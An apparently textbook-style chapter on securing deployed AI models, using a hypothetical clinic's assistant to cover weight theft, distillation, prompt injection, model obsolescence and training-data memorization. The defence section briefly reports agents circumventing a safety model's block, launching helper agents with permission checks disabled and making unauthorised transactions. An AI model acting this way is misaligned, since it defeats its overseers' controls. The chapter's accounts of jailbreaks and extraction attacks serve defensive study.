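A model's owner cannot undo the theft of its weights, because whoever has the file can run it without the owner's permission. The clinic can disable a stolen password by changing it, but retraining its model would not disable the stolen version, and the clinic has no way to count how many copies exist. RAND counted at least one such theft of a leading model, and perhaps two, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

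Size gives the largest models some protection. RAND estimated that their weights took up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or block. Over a connection that limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, one terabyte would take more than nine days to transfer. The clinic's 16-gigabyte model would take about three and a half hours, and the 4-gigabyte bedside copy less than an hour.

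### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the origin of the five security levels that people now use when discussing how well a laboratory protects its models. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and used their suggestions and published evidence to list 38 routes to a model's weights. It grouped them into nine categories:

| Category | Examples |
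|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software that nobody has updated, or flaws that the supplier doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting backdoors or coding errors in the login system |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a misconfigured server or a less secure copy of the data |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting machine-learning software, imitating the model through queries |
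| Reaching isolated data or networks | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment |
| Physical access | Planted devices, armed break-ins |
| Supply chain | Compromising suppliers of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, getting an accomplice hired |

The clinic's bedside device belongs in the fourth row, since it holds a copy of the model outside the protection of the main server.

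RAND also defined five classes of attacker by their resources, which SecurityWeek summarised as running from criminals looking for money to the best-funded state operations. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack route was for each class against an average technology company. Security level 1 is the protection needed against the weakest class, and level 5 is that needed against the strongest. RAND generally placed a defence in the lowest level at which the matching attack scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for at least one of the others, so an organisation that worries only about ordinary criminals can ignore these routes.

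The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on leaking signals and on whether attackers have large stocks of unknown software flaws. Their main point of agreement on AI-specific attacks was that nobody knew how feasible these were. RAND warned that its estimates could be too low, because states keep most of their successful operations secret.

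*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the levels from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them. Stolen weights give a thief one model, but a stolen technique can also help with the next. Techniques are also harder to protect, because they are in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can give one away in a conversation. The new report lists 44 routes and treats its levels as additions to those for weights. A laboratory might aim for level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its techniques.

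Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already be taking the lower-level measures. A normal company could probably achieve Level 3, which adds insider-threat programmes and network segmentation. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and companies might need help from the state to reach them.

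Laboratories' own statements are hard to place on this scale because outsiders can't tell from a list of controls which attackers those controls would stop. OpenAI, for example, says that it encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them and isolated its systems more strictly after deciding that the model might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused noncompliant internal work until that work met the new rules. According to SecurityWeek, the 2024 study concluded that current methods are unlikely to be able to secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

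### Copying a model by asking it questions

An attacker can imitate a model without its files by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training another model to produce similar ones. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. RAND lists it separately from model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the model itself from its outputs.

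Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the largest documented distillation campaigns. The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The prompts focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Some were requests for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is valuable training material. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, in effect using it as a reward model.

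Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the laboratories got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic used them to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. It had detailed evidence linking accounts to laboratories, including network addresses and other data about the requests, which it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But counts of exchanges don't show how much of any rival model's ability came from Claude. Fortune (2026) also questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

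An imitator gets less than someone who steals the files. The copy resembles the original mainly in the areas that the prompts covered, and the imitator still needs a model to train and the computing power to train it. But the imitator saves time and money by skipping much of the work of developing those abilities. According to Anthropic, the copy probably won't have the original's safeguards. The owner has a chance to interrupt the process, as Anthropic had when it detected MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. But closing the accounts doesn't take back the answers already collected, which at the clinic might include details about patients.

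### Defences and their gaps

Access control limits who can reach the weights. RAND's lifecycle guide recommends granting access by role and storing weights on secure servers, not local devices. The clinic can easily do this for its main model, but the bedside copy has to be stored locally because the network might fail. Access control is also weak against staff who misuse their access and outsiders who steal staff passwords. Laboratories can reduce this risk with an interface that lets employees run a model but not copy its weights.

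Encryption protects weights on a stolen drive or during a transfer. But the server has to decrypt them to run the model at a practical speed, and an intruder on that server may be able to read them from memory. Encryption in use reduces this risk with hardware that keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, or enclave. The owner's system can check a signed hash of the software in the enclave before releasing the key. An attacker might still exploit a flaw in that software or infer secrets from its timing or power use. An enclave also does not help against injection or distillation, because the model inside it answers prompts as usual.

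The bedside device has to start without a network, so the key must be stored on it. Encryption would then protect a drive that someone had removed, but perhaps not a whole stolen device, because it unlocks itself when turned on.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make. The campaigns that Anthropic described averaged about 670 exchanges per account (16 million ÷ 24,000), which a busy programmer might also reach. Limits slow copying and force the copier to open more accounts, but they didn't prevent copying in these campaigns. They are even less effective against indirect injection, because the attacker sends one letter and the clinic's own staff make the requests.

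Output monitoring can catch patterns that per-account limits miss. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and repetitive prompts about a narrow set of skills. One request for expert data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. People trying to copy a model respond by mixing their prompts with other customers' traffic. The clinic could use a simpler filter that blocks any reply containing another patient's name, but it would miss a reply that described the patient without naming them.

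Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access it needs for its task. Penligent, a security company, says this kind of thinking is at the core of OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, which advises designing the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited harm. In the referral letter example, the booking system could be set to accept changes only for the patient whose record the receptionist had open, so the planted instruction would fail even if the model followed it.

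The booking system has to enforce that restriction itself, because instructions to the model are not enough. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A written policy on when to ask for approval cut Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. Astra leaked data at about the same rate with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). In a separate test, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra never did. Anthropic found very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 starting helper agents with their permission checks turned off.

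Like a backdoor, an injection can still misuse any access the assistant keeps, such as by moving the right patient's appointment to the wrong day. The clinic can have the receptionist confirm each booking change, but this depends on the receptionist reading the requests carefully, which is hard to keep up when there are a hundred a day and almost all are correct.

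## Obsolete models that stay in service

If the clinic is still running the same assistant in five years, the weights will match the hash that its engineers recorded on the first day. But the assistant may be much less secure by then, because its security also depends on the letters it reads, the software around it and what attackers know.

### Three ways to become obsolete

While it is still in use, the clinic's assistant could become obsolete in any of these ways:

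- The world moves away from the training data. Doctors prescribe new drugs, hospitals redesign their referral forms, and a model trained on older letters makes more mistakes. Researchers call this concept drift.
- The supplier stops issuing fixes. Someone finds a flaw in the software that runs the model, and nobody repairs it.
- Attackers learn methods that the model's developer never trained it to resist.

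Each of these problems can occur without the others. The assistant may summarise letters as well as ever while running on software with a known security flaw, which the clinic's accuracy checks will not detect. A system can also be supported but outdated. A security company might patch its malware scanner every month while the model inside still classifies apps by what malware looked like ten years ago.

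Deprecation is a supplier's notice that it will withdraw a model or component, and retirement is taking a system out of service. A model can become obsolete without any notice or decision. Suppliers sometimes deprecate models that still work well, to make room for newer ones, and an obsolete model can run for years before anyone retires it.

### How malware detectors age

The clearest measurements of drift come from malware detection, where researchers have large collections of dated samples. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They then trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them, without retraining, on later apps.

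Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) with recall (the share of malware that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The detector that started out best, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. Its average results were:

| | Unseen apps from 2013–14 | Apps from 2016–17 | Apps from 2018–25 |
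|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 97.5% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps wrongly flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The bottom row suggests why an owner might not notice the problem. The detector went from missing almost no malware to missing nearly two-thirds of it, but false alarms halved, so users would have had less to complain about.

The F1 scores behind these averages vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 28 points in the later scores. How fast a model ages also depends on the data. When Haque and colleagues trained LightGBM on 2012 apps from an older collection, its F1 score fell less, from 86.0% on apps from 2013 to 68.2% on apps from 2015 to 2018.

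In *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers ran a similar test on 858,859 apps, this time training only on apps from 2013. LightGBM's F1 score fell from 91.6% on apps from 2014 to 40.3% for 2016–17 and 35.7% for 2018–25, though some detectors did better on the last period than on the one before. Harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than malware had, so some of the decline probably comes from ordinary software development and would have happened without attackers.

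Retraining slowed the decline in these tests but did not stop it. One method chose 400 new apps a month for labelling and retrained the detector on them. It scored 87.0% for 2016–17 and 70.5% for 2018–25, far better than the frozen detectors. Another adaptation method ended at 20.6%.

A different approach is to rely less on old samples. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that examine what an app does when it runs, with no training on earlier malware. A conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% accuracy in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021, while Moirae stayed between about 87% and 92%. But steady accuracy can hide a growing number of missed attacks. In 2021 Moirae caught only about 77% of the malware, because some malicious behaviour never appeared during the test run.

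The clinic's assistant does a different job from these malware detectors, and medical letters probably change more slowly than malware. But if the clinic adds a second model to spot planted instructions in referral letters, that filter will become outdated much as the detectors did.

### Old language models and new attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, tried 13 methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. One of the strongest, which keeps adjusting its prompt, succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), and never against o1-mini, Qwen2.5-Max or Gemini 2.0 Flash. But it succeeded 99% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 and 95% against Qwen3-235B, both newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

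*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 attack methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that attacks generally succeeded less often against newer models, especially within the same family. Some small models scored well only because they could not follow the attacker's complicated instructions. A clinic should therefore be careful about treating a small, old model's good score as a sign of strong defences.

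Older models also tend to be more vulnerable to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in the Gray Swan test, with up to 15 attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of indirect injection, reports success rates of 33.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.4. But its highest rate was 41.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, which is newer than GPT-5.

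A model's release date is only a rough guide to how well it resists jailbreaks, because improvement depends on how much developers invest in it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted investment, such as extra training and separate models that check conversations. More capable models were only slightly more robust. An old model stops receiving that investment when its developer turns to newer models.

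UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers got past the safeguards of both, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older system with a public attack, but more than seven hours to break the newer one with a new attack.

A frozen model becomes easier to attack as people publish more attack methods, even though its file doesn't change. If each method had an independent 2% chance of working on the clinic's assistant, the chance that at least one works would be 18% for 10 methods and 87% for 100. Real methods overlap, so the true figure would rise more slowly, but each new method can only add to the risk. A developer that still supports a model can train it to resist new methods or filter them out.

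Attacks designed for other models may also work on the clinic's model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks on vulnerable models rarely worked on robust ones. An attacker who breaks one of this year's most robust models may therefore have an attack that works on many weaker ones, including old models it was not designed for.

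### TorchServe, an archived model server

A model needs a program, called a model server, to load its weights, receive requests and return answers. Amazon and Meta jointly ran one such project, TorchServe, for models built with the PyTorch library. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms lists the project as archived in a security scorecard dated 11 August 2025. A PyTorch page now states that no more updates, bug fixes or security patches are planned, but still describes TorchServe as the default way to run PyTorch models on several platforms, including Amazon's SageMaker and Google's Vertex AI.

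TorchServe had serious flaws while it still had maintainers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library* (2023) warned of two, both with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, that could let remote attackers run their own code. One came from SnakeYAML, a separate library. SecurityWeek reported that Oligo, the security company behind the research, had found tens of thousands of TorchServe servers with a simple scan. Oligo also found that the default settings left the management interface open to anyone who could reach it. The PyTorch developers rated one of the flaws less severe than Oligo did.

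More flaws followed. One affected every version from 0.1.1 to 0.8.2, according to *PYSEC-2026-1972*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV. Another let attackers bypass the list of approved addresses from which the server could download models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-554* lists version 0.11.0 as the fix.

If the clinic had installed version 0.8.2 and never updated it, upgrading to the last release would fix these flaws, but not any discovered after the project ended. The last release also requires an access token by default, but PyTorch's sample commands for running language models turn that check off, so anyone who copied them may have an open server. It is unclear how many organisations are still exposed, because Oligo's scan took place well before the project was archived.

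Retraining the assistant would not fix any of this, because the fault is not in its weights. The clinic would have to move the model to a server that someone still maintains and then retest the whole system.

### Devices that outlast their support

Cars, industrial robots and hospital equipment often stay in use for more than ten years. The software inside them comes from several suppliers, and a device is only fully supported until the first of them stops:

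end of full support = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

where each *t* is the date on which one component loses support. For the clinic's bedside device, the dates might be:

| Component | Support ends |
|---|---|
| Device hardware | 2036 |
| Operating system | 2031 |
| Driver for the AI chip | 2030 |
| Software that runs the model | 2028 |
| Model | No date published |

In this example, full support ends in 2028 at the latest, eight years before the hardware's date. The clinic should treat the missing date for the model as a warning, because it may mean that nobody has promised to fix the model.

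Replacing one component can be difficult because the others depend on it. A new version of the software that runs the model may need a newer driver, which the chip's manufacturer may never release for old hardware. A replacement model may also be too large for the device's memory. At half a byte per weight, a model with 14 billion parameters would take up 7 gigabytes, which is too much for a device with 6. The clinic would have to find a smaller model or buy a new device.

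The consequences depend on the machine. A car's road-sign model may not recognise signs introduced after the car was built. Attackers can also buy the same car second-hand and study its model, and an evasion input that works on their car will probably work on others with the same weights. An outdated robot could injure someone. Changes to medical equipment may need new safety checks, which can delay updates even during the support period, and a hospital can't always switch a machine off while it waits.

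### Support periods and end dates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires manufacturers to handle security vulnerabilities in products with digital elements throughout a stated support period. Manufacturers must take the expected length of use into account when setting this period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must also tell buyers the month and year in which support will end.

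For the clinic, this would help most with ordinary software and equipment. The Act excludes medical devices and vehicles that have their own EU rules, so it may not cover the bedside device. The supplier's duty to fix vulnerabilities concerns weaknesses that attackers can exploit, so it would not normally require the supplier to retrain the model if the assistant becomes less accurate because doctors now prescribe different drugs.

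Support dates are also hard to track when every supplier publishes them differently. OASIS Open, a standards consortium, is developing OpenEoX, a common machine-readable format for stating when software and hardware reach end of support or end of life. The clinic's inventory software could use such a format to collect the dates in the table above and warn staff months before the first one.

The OASIS Open charter for the project covers both commercial and open-source products. When OASIS Open (2025) published a white paper on the format, its supporters included Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat. According to OWASP's *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (2026), the framework was still in development in April 2026. Its milestones include separate dates for the end of sales and the end of security support, which matters because a supplier may keep fixing a product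 for years after it stops selling it. These dates deal with only one form of obsolescence. The clinic can't learn from them when the model's training data will be too old or when someone will publish a new attack.

Companies that run models on their own servers publish deprecation schedules. In July 2023, for example, OpenAI announced that it would switch off text-davinci-003 and several other older models on 4 January 2024, giving customers about six months to move. Customers need to know which model version they depend on to use such a schedule. Some suppliers offer a general model name that always points to the latest version, which saves work but can put a new model into service before the customer has tested it.

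### Systems that cannot be updated

A clinic that cannot update or replace a system can isolate it. Engineers can take the system off the internet, put it on a separate part of the network and allow connections only from the few machines that need it. They can also cut its permissions so that, for example, an old assistant can read the appointment list but not change it.

Isolation works best against flaws like those in TorchServe, which an attacker has to reach over a network. It is less useful against planted instructions, because staff will still bring in the referral letter that contains them, and it does nothing about drift. It can also make maintenance harder, because someone has to carry updates to the device by hand and the clinic may not see its logs until someone collects them. Isolation is therefore better as a temporary measure with a replacement date than as a reason to keep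 the system indefinitely.

Drift needs a different remedy, which is retraining. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a course on securing AI that handles personal data, describes two ways to retrain. Engineers can update the existing model with new data, which is quick, or rebuild it from a mixture of old and new data, which costs more. The quick method risks catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites what the model learned earlier. At the clinic, updating the assistant with recent letters could improve its knowledge of new drugs but make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

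### When the replacement is less secure

A newer model is often more secure overall but worse in some way. Anthropic's safety tests of Mythos 5.1 gave mixed results compared with Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the system prompt on Anthropic's website improved its handling of harmful requests, so customers who use the model without them may get weaker protection.

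Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that robustness did not improve steadily across three Anthropic models.

Changing the model can also break safeguards around it. The clinic may have written a filter that looks for patient names in a certain format, and the new model may format them differently. Staff may have learned to recognise the old model's warnings. If the clinic moves to a new base model, it has to repeat the fine-tuning, and none of its earlier security tests apply to the result.

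The clinic should therefore keep its old security tests, run them on both models and compare the results test by test. For example, the old model might fail 10 of 200 tests and the new one 6. If the old model passed 4 of those 6, the upgrade has introduced four new vulnerabilities, even though the total number of failures fell. The clinic also needs tests for attacks that appeared after it installed the old model.

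For critical systems, the same course recommends running the old and new versions in parallel for a short time. This makes it easier to go back if the new one fails, but the clinic then has two systems to protect, and going back restores the old weaknesses. A supplier that gives only a few weeks' notice may leave customers no time for any of this. The risk of switching is a reason to begin testing early, but it does not justify keeping a model that attackers already know how to break.

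### Open weights cannot be withdrawn

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch off an obsolete version for everyone. Once a developer has published the weights, it can delete the download page, release a better version or ask people to stop using the old one, but it has no control over copies on other people's machines. Others may have fine-tuned, compressed or merged those copies and published the results under new names. The same is true of stolen weights, and PromptRiskDB's *Non-decomissionability of models with open weights* lists published and stolen weights as a single risk.

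UK AISI points out that a developer cannot patch jailbreaks and other weaknesses in an open-weight model because it no longer hosts the model. Users can install a corrected version, but attackers can keep using the old one. Attackers can also cheaply remove a model's refusal training and turn off any separate monitoring.

Open weights do protect the clinic if the developer suddenly ends its service or goes out of business, because the assistant will keep working. But nobody outside the clinic will switch the assistant off when it becomes unsafe, and the developer may not know that the clinic exists, so it may be unable to warn it. The clinic has to set its own review dates and decide when to stop using the model.

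## How model weights retain training data

When the clinic stops using its assistant, the old weights may still hold parts of its patients' letters. Training makes the model slightly more likely to generate each letter, and if the effect on one letter is strong enough, the model can reproduce passages from it. How much someone could recover from the old weights depends on how much the model memorized. Researchers can measure memorization, though most of their evidence concerns books and web pages, not medical letters.

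### Memorization and generalization

A model can complete a letter correctly without having memorized it. Thousands of letters thank a colleague for a referral, and any model with a general knowledge of medical letters could finish that sentence. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) separates memorization from general knowledge by measuring how far a model can compress a text. The higher the probability a model assigns to a text, the shorter the code needed to write it down. A text with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1.

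They define unintended memorization as

mem(*x*) = *H*(*x* | *θ*) − *H*(*x* | *θ*, *θ̂*)

Here *x* is the letter, *θ̂* is the trained model, and *θ* is a reference model that represents general knowledge of such letters. *H*(*x* | *θ*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of the letter given only the reference model, and *H*(*x* | *θ*, *θ̂*) is the length given both models. The difference is the information the trained model adds about this particular letter. Generalization is the rest of the trained model's information about the letter, which it could have learned from other letters.

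Nobody can compute the shortest possible description exactly, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the models' probabilities. For the second term, they use whichever model gives the text the higher probability. Suppose a letter contains a 50-token sentence about a patient's operation. If the reference model gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, the sentence takes 3 bits per token, or 150 bits. If the clinic's model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2, the sentence takes 50 bits, so the clinic's model has memorized 100 bits of it. The result would be zero for a stock closing phrase that both models predict equally well.

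If the clinic used the model from before fine-tuning as the reference, it would count the general style of its letters as memorization. A fairer reference would be a model fine-tuned on the clinic's other letters but not on the one being tested.

### Extraction, membership inference and model inversion

Extraction means recovering the training text itself. An attacker gives the model the beginning of a passage and examines how the model continues it. An attacker who has never seen the training text can't easily tell a memorized diagnosis from an invented one, but this gives only partial protection, because a false diagnosis attached to a real name can also do harm.

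Membership inference means determining whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it. If the clinic treats only one condition, confirming that someone's letter was in the training set reveals that the person probably has that condition.

The simplest method checks whether the model's error on the letter, its loss, is below a cutoff. But a routine letter has a low loss in almost any model. A better method compares two explanations for the loss, using a likelihood ratio:

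Λ(*x*) = *p*(ℓ | *x* in the training data) ÷ *p*(ℓ | *x* not in the training data)

- *x* is the letter that the attacker is asking about.
- ℓ is the target model's loss on that letter, equal to −log *p*(*x* | *θ̂*).
- The *p* above the division sign is the probability density of that loss among models trained with the letter, and the *p* below it is the density among models trained without it.
- Λ is the ratio of the two. The attacker concludes that the clinic used the letter if Λ is higher than a chosen threshold.

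The attacker estimates the densities by training similar models, some with the letter and some without, and recording each model's loss on the letter. Suppose the losses average 1.0 with the letter and 1.6 without it, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the clinic's model has a loss of 1.1, Λ is about 20. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the letter, but it may not be conclusive. If the attacker expects only one in 100 candidate letters to have been in the training data, a ratio of 20 raises the probability for this letter from 1% to about 17%.

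In model inversion, the attacker infers features of the training data or of a person. Suppose the clinic also had a model that recommended drug doses from age, weight and a genetic marker. Someone who knew a patient's age, weight and dose could try each possible marker and see which one led the model to recommend that dose. This relies on a general link between the marker and the dose, so it might work even for a patient whose records were removed from the training data or were never in it.

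Membership inference is generally easier than extraction. When Morris and colleagues tried both on models trained on web text, membership inference always did better. In some cases it had an F1 score of 0.97 (guessing scores 0.5) while extraction recovered nothing. Even if the clinic tries to extract letters and gets none, an attacker may still be able to tell whose letters the model was trained on.

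The same team found that membership inference becomes harder as the training set grows relative to the model. They fitted a formula to this pattern and tested it on larger models. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula predicted F1 scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 at three dataset sizes, and the team measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. The formula also implies that the simple loss test is no better than guessing on an average text from a modern language model's original training data, because developers train these models on at least 100 tokens per parameter.

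This gives the clinic little reassurance, because its 50,000 letters are a very small set for a model of that size. If they average 500 tokens each, they come to 25 million tokens, or about 0.003 per parameter. The formula describes models trained from scratch, so it can't predict a score for the letters.

### How much a model can store

To measure storage capacity, Morris and colleagues had to rule out generalization. They trained small models on random sequences, where learning one sequence gives no help with the next. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained

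64 × log₂ 2,048 = 64 × 11 = 704 bits

After training, the researchers calculated how many bits someone with the model would still need to write down all the sequences, and subtracted this from the original total to get the amount memorized. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off, and the researchers took the maximum as the model's capacity. Across models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew roughly in proportion to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the storage for each weight from two bytes to four raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

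For the clinic's model, 3.6 bits per parameter would mean

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

A letter of about 350 words takes up roughly 2 kilobytes, so 50,000 letters need about 100 megabytes. By this estimate, the model has room for 36 times that much. The compressed bedside copy still has 4 bits per weight, so its smaller size doesn't guarantee that the letters are gone.

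The 3.6 gigabytes is a rough ceiling extrapolated from much smaller models, not a forecast of how much will leak. The clinic's model is 400 times as large as the largest one in the capacity test. The test models trained only on random sequences, for a million steps. The clinic's model had already trained on a great deal of other text before it was trained on the letters, and its engineers would normally fine-tune it for far fewer steps. An attacker may also be unable to recover everything that a model stores.

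Capacity also varies between designs. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes the same kind of test on another family of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter. At that rate the clinic's model could hold about 0.8 gigabytes, still eight times the size of the letters. Neither figure is an exact ceiling, because better training might have stored more in the same weights. But lack of space is unlikely to keep a patient's letter out of the model.

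### Books extracted from models

Books are useful for studying extraction because researchers can check a model's output against the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and took a passage of 100 tokens at each step. They then calculated the probability that a model given the first 50 tokens would produce the next 50 exactly:

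*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Each term is the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, given all the earlier ones. The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. This test is stricter than it sounds, because a passage would meet the threshold if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance (*p* of about 0.5%) but not if it gave each an 80% chance (*p* of about 0.001%).

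To check that they weren't counting lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on a model that its developer had not trained on whole copyrighted books. They also tested Meta's Llama models on four books published after their training data ended. Apart from standard copyright notices and famous quotations, almost nothing came close to the threshold.

Most models had memorized little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, reproduced only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3. But it had memorized some popular books almost completely. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

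| Model and book | Share extracted at *p* ≥ 1% | At *p* ≥ 10% | At *p* ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book when researchers gave it only the first six tokens. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match.

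The average can therefore be low even when the model has memorized a document in full, so the clinic would need to test individual letters and not just report an average. It would also need to vary the length of its prompts. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Commercial models have safeguards meant to stop them repeating training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on 13 books in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book nearly exactly.

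In their best runs, researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers jailbroke them. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures aren't a ranking. Most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

Safeguards of this kind block an output but leave the memorized text in the weights. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can bring it out again. Their team fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full text. Given only descriptions of the content, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out text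 from books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Fine-tuning on synthetic text had much less effect, which suggests that training on real authors' writing reactivated text memorized during the original training.

Someone with the clinic's old weights could try the same thing by training the model further on medical letters from elsewhere. This might well fail, because a patient's letter may appear only once in the training data, while a popular novel appears many times, in whole copies and quotations. But a clinic that tested its model before retirement and recovered nothing can't assume that nothing could be recovered after a stranger had trained it further.

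### What makes a model memorize more

Repetition explains much of the book results. The seven largest models in Cooper and colleagues' study all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that many websites have copied. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, carefully removed duplicates from their web text. Once the training set was large enough, their models completed passages from it about as often as passages they had never seen, so generalization could explain the correct completions.

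The clinic may have more repetition in its letters than it realises. A draft and a final version may both be in the training folder, and a patient with 40 letters will have the same name and diagnosis in each. Removing exact duplicates leaves those 40 letters in place. Each extra pass through the training data also repeats every letter.

Larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.1 8B, the same size as the clinic's model, memorized much less than Llama 3.1 70B. But a smaller model can memorize more of a particular text. Pythia 12B reproduced slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50% level than Llama 3.1 70B did. Developers' training choices also matter. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 49.1% of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 5.8% from Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model.

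Fine-tuning adds its own risk because it usually involves several passes through a small, specialised dataset. The clinic's model also trains on the letters last, so no later training weakens their influence. The engineers can watch for memorization by comparing the model's loss on the training letters with its loss on letters held out of training. If the loss keeps falling only on the training letters, the model is learning details of individual letters and training should stop.

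### Differential privacy and its cost

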